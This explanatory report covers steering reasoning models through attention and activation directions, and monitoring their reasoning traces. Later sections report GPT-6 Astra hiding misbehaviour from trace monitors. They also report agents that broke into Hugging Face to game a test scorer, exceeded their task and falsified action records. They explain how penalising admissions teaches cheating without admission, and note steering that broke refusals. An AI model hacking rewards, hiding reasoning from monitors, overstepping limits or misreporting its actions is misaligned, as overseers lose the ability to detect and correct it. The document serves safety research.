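Results on the five tests of a reliable handle are mixed. A larger boost generally makes the model follow the instruction more, until the text loses relevance or breaks down. But random edits can work almost as well as learned ones. On Qwen3-4B's conflicting facts, SEKA reached 95.0 percent with random directions in the selected heads and 99.0 percent with learned directions. A random projection also lengthens a key, which strengthens matches that already exist. The learned directions mattered much more in Gemma3-12B, where they reached 98.9 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for random directions.

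How much steering affects behaviours other than the target depends on the method and its strength. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used PASTA to emphasise instructions to refuse harmful requests, two of the seven models also refused every harmless request. V-Steer changed scores by only 2 points on average when the system and user instructions agreed, but it made the model 8.6 points worse at resisting hijacking attempts.

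The recipes carry over well between models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, but less well between tasks. V-Steer did not help when the conflicting instruction came from a software tool's output. A simpler version that boosts the whole system message and weakens the whole user message reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 66.1 to 57.6 percent. When the user message was weakened less, the score fell by 1.9 points and compliance still rose from 6.8 to 60.6 percent.

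Prompting sometimes works as well as internal steering. On the pronoun task, Qwen3-4B scored 93.9 percent with asterisks around the instruction, slightly more than the 93.3 percent it scored with SEKA. But when instructions conflicted, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message never raised compliance above 32 percent. Internal steering is most useful when a model persistently prioritizes the wrong part of its prompt. These experiments boosted attention to parts of prompts, so they do not show whether boosting attention to a sentence in a reasoning trace would improve the reasoning.

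Successful steering shows that changing attention weights can change a model's answer, but not that attention explained the original behaviour. The dispute over attention as explanation had already made it clear that changing the weights can change the answer in some models. A model might ignore an instruction because a later layer overrides it, and a large enough boost to the attention on that instruction could still overcome the later layer's effect. Similarly, the random vector broke Llama's refusals, but this doesn't show that the model had refused because it lacked that vector.

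V-Steer's head selection is better evidence, because the method uses the unsteered run to predict which heads to edit, and editing only the other heads did not help. Even so, V-Steer changes the relative strength of the two instructions by a factor of 14, which may be far more than it varies between ordinary runs. A more direct test would copy only the attention weights from a run in which the model obeys the system message into a run on a similar prompt in which it doesn't. If the model then obeyed, naturally occurring differences in attention would be enough to explain why it hadn't obeyed before.

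## Steering a model with directions found in its reasoning traces

Attention steering changes how much a model draws on text already in its context. A steering vector changes the residual stream directly, so it can push a model towards a habit, such as checking its work, even without an instruction in the prompt.

### How to find a direction for backtracking

The usual method, called difference of means, needs only some traces and a label for each sentence:

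1. Collect traces and label each sentence by what it does, such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty.
2. Average the model's activations over all sentences with one label.
3. Subtract a baseline, usually the average over all sentences.
4. Do this at every layer and choose the layer where the resulting vector has the most effect.
5. While the model writes a new trace, add the vector at that layer to get more of the behaviour, or subtract it to get less.

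Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. Two backtracking sentences have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two other sentences have (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average (1, 1). The average over all four is (3, 1.5), so the steering vector is (5, 2) − (3, 1.5) = (2, 0.5). If the model's current activation is (1, 1), adding the vector once gives (3, 1.5), and adding it twice gives (5, 2), the backtracking average. Subtracting it once gives (−1, 0.5).

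Using only the other two sentences as the baseline would give (4, 1), which has the same direction and twice the length. In general, if a fraction f of the sentences has the label, subtracting the overall average gives (1 − f) times the difference between the labelled and unlabelled averages. The choice between these two baselines therefore affects only the vector's length.

The vector contains every average difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. If the second number in the example represents how late a sentence comes in the trace, and backtracking tends to come late, then adding the vector also causes the rest of the network to process the text as if it came later in the trace.

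### Backtracking and doubt in distilled models

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to three distilled R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, from spatial puzzles to probability, and GPT-4o labelled the models' traces. The team made vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. The averages included the token just before each labelled passage, where the model may be choosing its next step.

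They chose a layer with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much adding a vector would change the model's next-token predictions. They avoided early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected particular words. The best layers were in the middle of the network or somewhat later, such as layer 12 in the Llama model.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased the share of tokens that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that steering vectors control reasoning reliably. But they stopped every trace after at most 1,000 tokens and judged success by how often the labelled behaviour appeared, which does not show whether the answers got better or worse.

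A label of "backtracking" also leaves open what kind of change occurred, because it could fit several cases. Suppose a steered model finishes a sum and writes "Wait, let me check that". If it then repeats its earlier lines, steering has changed only the wording, whereas if it tries a second method, steering has changed the reasoning. The answer may stay the same even then, because the second method may confirm the first.

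### A direction from the base model

The distilled models started as base models, trained only to continue text. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the backtracking direction already existed in the base model. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled R1 version on the same traces, written by the distilled model, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations.

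The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model at layer 10 caused about as much backtracking as adding the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something useful for backtracking, and training on reasoning traces apparently taught the distilled model to use it.

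Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so the vector might simply have made those words more likely. Two findings count against this. The most effective vectors came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence. According to the logit lens, the base model's vector did not favour "wait" or "but", so later layers must turn the direction into those words.

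The vector also had a much larger effect than random noise or vectors for other behaviours. But noise alone noticeably increased the use of "wait", so part of the vector's effect could be a general reaction to disturbance.

The direction's activity poorly predicted where the unsteered model would backtrack. The direction was active throughout the traces, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models and present the result as proof that a base model can contain such a representation.

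### What reasoning training adds

If base models already have the necessary abilities, steering them at the right moments should make them reason better. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. The base model generates the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two predict different next tokens, a small sparse autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 reasoning behaviours, and the vector for that behaviour steers the base model. The team trained these vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, rather than computing them as differences of means.

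In four model pairs where the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, steering closed an average of 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the two models on three sets of mathematics problems, while changing only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. On school mathematics, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 69.5 to 95.5 percent, close to the reasoning model's 97.2 percent.

Steering helped the base models of the distilled R1 models much less. The abstract gives an average of 11 percent, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B, which learned by both methods. The four distilled models alone average 8.5 percent. Steering did not help the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, which fits their finding that the base model has a backtracking direction but does not respond to it.

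Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The directions and their timing both matter. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, steering with random vectors of the same length made the base models worse, and choosing the behaviour at random cut the recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent.

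However, the base model gets guidance from the reasoning model, which runs at every token and shows where the base model is about to diverge from it. The experiment shows that a few vectors can be enough for the base model to reason this well with such guidance, but it doesn't show that the vectors would be enough alone.

Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored lower on school mathematics than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. It is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so it may often have failed to finish or to state its answer clearly, and steering could fix that without improving its reasoning. As the team acknowledges, recovery may also have been low for distilled models because the training failed to find good vectors for them.

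### A direction from stated confidence

The vectors described so far came from examples of the behaviour they were meant to control. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) instead derived a direction from a model's stated confidence and tested whether that direction also controlled backtracking. They ran Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

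They focused on answer proposals, which are sentences where the model states an answer and could plausibly stop. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace, though about 87 percent of traces contained only one distinct answer. At each proposal, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average digit, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The confidence direction is the average activation for high-confidence proposals minus the average for low-confidence ones.

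For comparison, they made a commitment direction by subtracting the average at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. A word such as "wait" or "but" followed earlier proposals at least half the time and final ones at most about 2 percent of the time.

The table shows how much each measure changes when steering at a single token goes from subtracting the direction to adding it. Backtracking is the probability that the next word signals a change of course, in percentage points, and confidence is in points on the 0-to-9 scale.

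| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Confidence, confidence direction | Confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Distilled R1 | 74.4 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did, but the commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.12.

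A plausible explanation is that the model computes its confidence before it decides whether to continue. If it uses its confidence to make that decision, changing the confidence also changes the decision, but changing the decision directly does not change the confidence. Logit lens results support this explanation. In Olmo, the confidence direction corresponded to words such as "flawless" and "questionable", while the commitment direction corresponded to "However", "But" and the marker that ends the trace.

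As with attention steering, successfully steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model normally works this way, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. In the distilled R1 model, adding the confidence direction strongly reduced backtracking, but the direction's strength at a proposal didn't correlate with whether the model stopped there.

### Shorter traces and the cost in accuracy

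Cheng and colleagues then steered the model at every token after a proposal. When steering began after a proposal in the middle of a trace, adding the confidence direction shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four proposals. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and almost five proposals. Accuracy changed little, partly because the team chose steering strengths that kept it close to the original.

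Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be, so the team also steered weakly from the first token, or from token 5,000 onwards. The table shows the average changes over the five sets of questions, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
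| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 | −8.4% | −0.4 | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| Distilled R1 | −20.0% | −1.2 | −10.4% | −0.7 |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes a model overconfident at steps where it should reconsider. Olmo's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition problems fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent with early steering and recovered to 79.2 percent with delayed steering. But with 30 problems and four traces each, five points is only six answers. The distilled R1 model did worse on AIME with delayed steering (58.3 percent) than with steering from the start (60.8 percent), so these results do not establish that delaying steering protects accuracy on hard problems.

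Average accuracy can also hide cases where steering stops a model before it corrects itself. In one AIME example, Olmo reached the correct answer, 107, then raised the possibility that a smaller number might work. When steered from the same point, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and finished. Steering changed the wording and cut the search short but did not change the answer. If 107 had been wrong, the same steering could have prevented the correction.

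### From a direction to edited heads and neurons

Adding a vector at one layer affects everything later layers read from the residual stream. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead use the vector to choose which attention heads and feed-forward neurons to edit permanently. If W is the matrix with which one of these components writes to the residual stream, the edit adds

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

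Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length one, and λ sets the strength. The edit multiplies the component's output along v̂ by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a head's output along v̂ is 2, ‖Wᵀv̂‖ is 4 and λ is 1, the edit raises that output to 2.5.

The value of λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's output for its average input. The edit strengthens components with positive g, which usually push towards the behaviour, and weakens those with negative g. It leaves components with g near zero unchanged. For example, with a threshold of 0.2 and a scale of 0.3, g = 0.5 gives λ = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.3 = 1, g = −0.35 gives λ = −0.5, and g = 0.15 gives no edit.

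The edited model needs no intervention while it generates text, so it runs at normal speed. Sun and colleagues tested the method on two reasoning models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. At matched accuracy, it reduced trace length 12.2 percent more than the best of three steering methods. It also did better at making other models refuse harmful requests and prefer true answers.

Edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly to a few attention heads, while edits for shorter traces were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues think this spread is why two methods that steer at a single layer barely shortened the traces. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues shortened traces by steering at one point in the network, though in larger models and with a different vector.

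The pattern of edits is also weaker evidence about mechanism than Sun and colleagues suggest. The method selects components whose outputs point along the steering vector, and the main experiments edit all of them together, so the results do not show that any particular head or neuron is necessary for the behaviour.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

The first test of whether a vector can reliably steer a model is whether its effect goes in the predicted direction, and an average can hide inputs that fail this test. If a vector raises the score on 60 of 100 inputs by two points and lowers it on the other 40 by one, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

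Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested how steering affected individual inputs for 40 behaviours in two chat models. Each input was a question with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The team varied the strength of the steering vector and measured how fast the model's preference for that answer grew. For several behaviours, the preference fell on almost half of the inputs as the strength increased.

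The answer labels caused some of this variation. Steering worked better for one behaviour when the intended answer was option A, and for another when it was option B, even though the training examples used both labels equally often.

A master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by Braun (2026), examines when steering is unreliable. For each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2, Braun measured the difference in activation between the two answers to each training question, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to the vector. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which represents neither of them well because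 the cosine similarity is only 0.32.

Researchers can run this check before steering. Braun also found that steering worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. He concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Seven styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. As with attention weights, finding one set of numbers that works does not show which set the model normally uses.

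Braun tested older chat models on two-option questions, as did Tan and colleagues, so the failure rates they found may not apply to reasoning traces. But the evidence for reasoning vectors consists mostly of averages over many tasks, which could hide similar failures.

### Side effects and transfer to new tasks

The reasoning vectors clearly outperformed random vectors and noise, which are useful controls for specificity. Showing that a vector changes only the intended behavior is harder. The confidence direction changed stated confidence, tone, the number of proposals and trace length. This is reasonable if confidence drives all four, but it would be a drawback for a developer who wanted shorter traces without more confident language.

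Confidence directions seem to transfer between tasks better than directions for many other behaviours. Within each model, the directions that Cheng and colleagues derived from the five sets of questions had cosine similarities of at least 0.85, and the best one usually worked on the other sets too. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, but generally less well, and that they failed for several behaviours. The method for finding a backtracking or confidence vector has worked in several models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, mostly on problems with a definite answer.

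### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. The model had to work the concept into its response while following an unrelated instruction. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. A response that ignored the instruction therefore scored zero overall, even if it mentioned the concept often.

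A direction that controls a model's output poorly can still be good for reading its activations. Difference-of-means steering averaged 0.239, while prompting averaged 0.894, and stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction. Yet the same directions were among the best at detecting whether a text contained the concept, averaging 0.942 out of 1, compared with 0.929 for prompting.

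Better methods narrow the gap with prompting. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for both detection and steering, and it scored 0.543. Sparse autoencoder features scored only 0.165, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that these features come close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights, when they are better selected and labelled. In the original comparison, LoRA scored 0.615, still well below prompting.

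A habit like backtracking may be harder to request in words than a topic like the Golden Gate Bridge. For reasoning, the closest comparison between steering and added text comes from Cheng and colleagues, who inserted confident or doubtful sentences into the trace where the model proposed an answer. In all three models, adding a confident sentence after a proposal ended the reasoning sooner than steering at one token did. Steering lowered the probability of a backtracking word more, and it was better at making a model continue when it was about to stop.

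Cheng and colleagues call steering more reliable than inserting a written sentence, but the written sentence worked better for shortening a trace. Those sentences were also handwritten, and Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had less effect in the blackmail scenario than ones the model wrote itself. Both methods require someone to intervene while the model is reasoning, whereas an instruction such as "stop once you have checked your answer" can be included in the question.

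## Evidence from training and deployed systems

Developers also read reasoning traces to find out what a model is doing during training and in ordinary use. A trace monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads traces and flags signs of misbehaviour. Developers can then block the response, substitute a safer action or examine the case.

Korbak and colleagues note that models that exploited flaws in their training rewards, or obeyed malicious text on a website, often wrote in their traces that they were doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Traces have also helped developers find faulty evaluations, including ones that a model had identified as tests.

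A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Korbak and colleagues call these necessity and propensity, and say it is unclear how much each contributed to past successes in monitoring chains of thought. Evidence that depends on propensity is easier to lose, because training can remove the tendency without making the model less capable.

### How training can separate words from actions

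Reinforcement learning makes attempts that score above the model's average more likely and the rest less likely. If the reward also depends on the trace, training can increase the reward by changing the trace, the model's actions or both.

Suppose a model writes code that is scored by automatic tests, and it can pass the tests without solving the task. Half of its attempts are honest and receive an average reward of 0.3. The other half exploit the tests and receive 1, and most of their traces contain an admission of this. The developer then subtracts 1 whenever a monitor finds an admission, which lowers the average reward across all attempts to 0.25.

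| Attempt | Share | Reward before penalty | Reward after penalty | Difference from new average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.05 |
| Cheats and admits it | 40% | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cheats without admitting it | 10% | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |

Cheating without admitting it now has by far the largest advantage, so training makes it more common. The monitor finds fewer admissions, and the developer may conclude that the penalty worked. Rewarding careful-sounding traces carries the same risk, since the model can learn to write them whatever it does next.

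The result is different if the model has to work out in writing how to cheat. If silent attempts succeed only one time in ten, their average reward is 0.1. The overall average is then 0.16, and only honest attempts are above it. A penalty on the trace is therefore most likely to hide misbehaviour that requires little reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues cite early work by Baker and colleagues (2025) as evidence that monitors that read traces can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only actions, but that training on the trace may make it a less faithful account of the model's decisions.

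Training can still shape the trace when the reward excludes it. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training answers to please people can change the traces too. Developers may also use a monitor that reads traces to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Later models can then still earn reward by exploiting the flaws that earlier traces didn't reveal. Training on answers alone can also make traces harder to read, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages suggests.

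Korbak and colleagues accept that training the trace directly might make a model's reasoning safer, and that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of readability. They ask developers to measure the loss, publish the results and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if its traces become much less informative.

### Predicting behaviour instead of explaining it

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer a particular property of a model's behaviour from its trace. The trace has to support correct predictions, but unlike a faithful trace, it doesn't have to describe what caused the output. For example, if a model settles on its answer early and then writes out reasons that don't affect it, a monitor may still be able to predict the answer from those reasons. A faithful trace can also be hard to monitor, since it could describe the computation exactly but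 in a code the monitor can't read.

Monitorability also depends on the monitor and the behavior it checks for. A better monitor can raise the score of an unchanged model, and a trace that reveals cheating on code may reveal nothing about bias.

Guan and colleagues published a set of monitorability tests in 2025, which OpenAI and others now use. The tests are of three types:

- An intervention test changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and asks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
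- A process test uses problems with few valid solutions, such as physics questions that require certain theorems, and asks whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test asks whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the code cheats.

A monitor could catch every case of cheating by flagging every trace, so its score must also account for false alarms. For outcome tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the share of bad cases the monitor flags and the share of good cases it clears. OpenAI reports the product of the two rates, which is the square of this mean. On OpenAI's measure, a monitor that flags 80 percent of bad cases and clears 90 percent of good ones scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores zero, and flagging at random scores at most 0.25.

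In intervention tests, as in hint tests, some answers would have been the same without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. If a model passes a task 20 percent of the time without a hint and 50 percent with it, the hint accounts for at least 30 of every 50 passes, or 60 percent. A monitor that attributes 45 percent of the passes to the hint scores 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. Scores are capped at 1, so a monitor that attributes every pass to the hint gets a perfect score. The correction is useful, but false alarms need a separate check.

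In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate traces, without any interventions. It rates a trace's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models in 2025 scored highly on both. But a model that works backwards from a hint can also write a complete and readable argument, so high coverage does not rule out rationalisation. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models.

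### Less informative traces in GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's new flagship model is substantially less monitorable than earlier ones. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using tests including those by Guan and colleagues. Monitors that read only the traces, or both traces and actions, did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Monitors that read only actions and answers did better on Astra.

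Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote almost nothing. In three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. The gap remained in two other tests, including one that added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of the opinion, much like the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues describe.

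In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less skilfully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the monitor, and it might read traces in its own style more easily than Astra's, so part of the gap in scores could be due to the choice of monitor.

OpenAI also tested controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own trace, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can shape its trace on request may also be able to hide its reasoning. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent, and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the kind of instruction and the test, so controllability is not a direct measure of monitorability.

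Astra can also do more than Sol without a trace, so fewer tasks require it to write down its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long mathematics competition problems take humans when each model can solve half of them without a trace. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra's figure may be too high if it saw some of the problems in training.

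OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while doing other work, choosing problems that required at least 1,000 tokens of output. A monitor with access to Astra's traces and actions noticed every time. It had been told to look for unrelated mathematics, which made its job easier, but the result still supports the argument that difficult reasoning has to appear in the text.

When told to hide misbehaviour that needed less reasoning, Astra sometimes succeeded, while monitors almost always caught Sol. In one test, Astra became harder to monitor once it was told that a monitor would read its traces. In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed the model to misbehave, so the results show what it can do rather than how often it would do so unprompted.

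### Why the traces changed

Astra's controllability grew during reinforcement learning, and the increase was correlated with its ability to work without a trace. OpenAI has not established the cause, but it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure from grading traces was involved. If so, hiding traces from the programs that score a model during training isn't enough to keep the traces informative.

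Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses hint tests to track two models through training, and presents monitorability as a by-product of rewarding answers that a program can check.

Another possible cause is Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass a token through the same layers several times before writing the next one, allowing more serial computation without text. The safety experts Fortune quoted were mainly worried that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the change in controllability, but that statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to solve problems without a trace.

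OpenAI still considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In simulated runs of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI's production monitor reads traces, so a model with less informative traces could receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because many serious violations are visible in a model's actions, and monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

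### Reading agents' traces after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

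The traces help explain why the agents kept looking for other ways to cheat after they had found a way to produce the codes they needed to pass the test. In their traces, they wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that no such check existed. The agents expressed the same belief in their messages to one another, so the traces aren't the only evidence for this explanation.

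METR also concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, not to steal answers. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 traces as showing interest in the scorer and 89 as showing interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or other attempts as the main motive for about 30. This evidence is weaker because the investigators found the two motives hard to separate and had no time to inspect the classifications closely.

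The agents' actions support some of the other motives they stated. In many traces, agents wrote that they wanted to help other agents, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only benefit others. METR traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts to check how complete the records were. It estimates that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

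The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests of Astra, the traces also frequently discussed the limits of the task before the model exceeded them. A monitor shouldn't treat a discussion of the rules as evidence that the model will follow them.

At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of actions, apparently all small tests. The agents made little effort to alter their reasoning text. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, so the agents had learned to write them as if no scorer would read them, but also offers other explanations. In these transcripts, the trace may have been more reliable than the record of actions, which investigators would normally trust more.

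Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak in the traces, and only three to six agents considered alerting anyone. These gaps are harder to interpret because a model can omit a motive from its trace, and the automated searches may have missed some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR also found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

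The investigators could not run the main model involved, so they could not resample its traces or test whether an agent would still have joined the attack with one of its stated reasons removed. A motive that appears in a trace may not have caused the action that followed, as the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail scenario showed.

Attention patterns have no comparable role in these accounts. METR's two main sources were text. In its discussion of monitorability, OpenAI names activation monitoring and confessions as possible additions to reading traces, but does not mention attention patterns. Storage alone would make attention patterns difficult to use for long agent runs. One head's full pattern for a million tokens would take about 2 terabytes, and many of the transcripts METR studied were several million tokens long.
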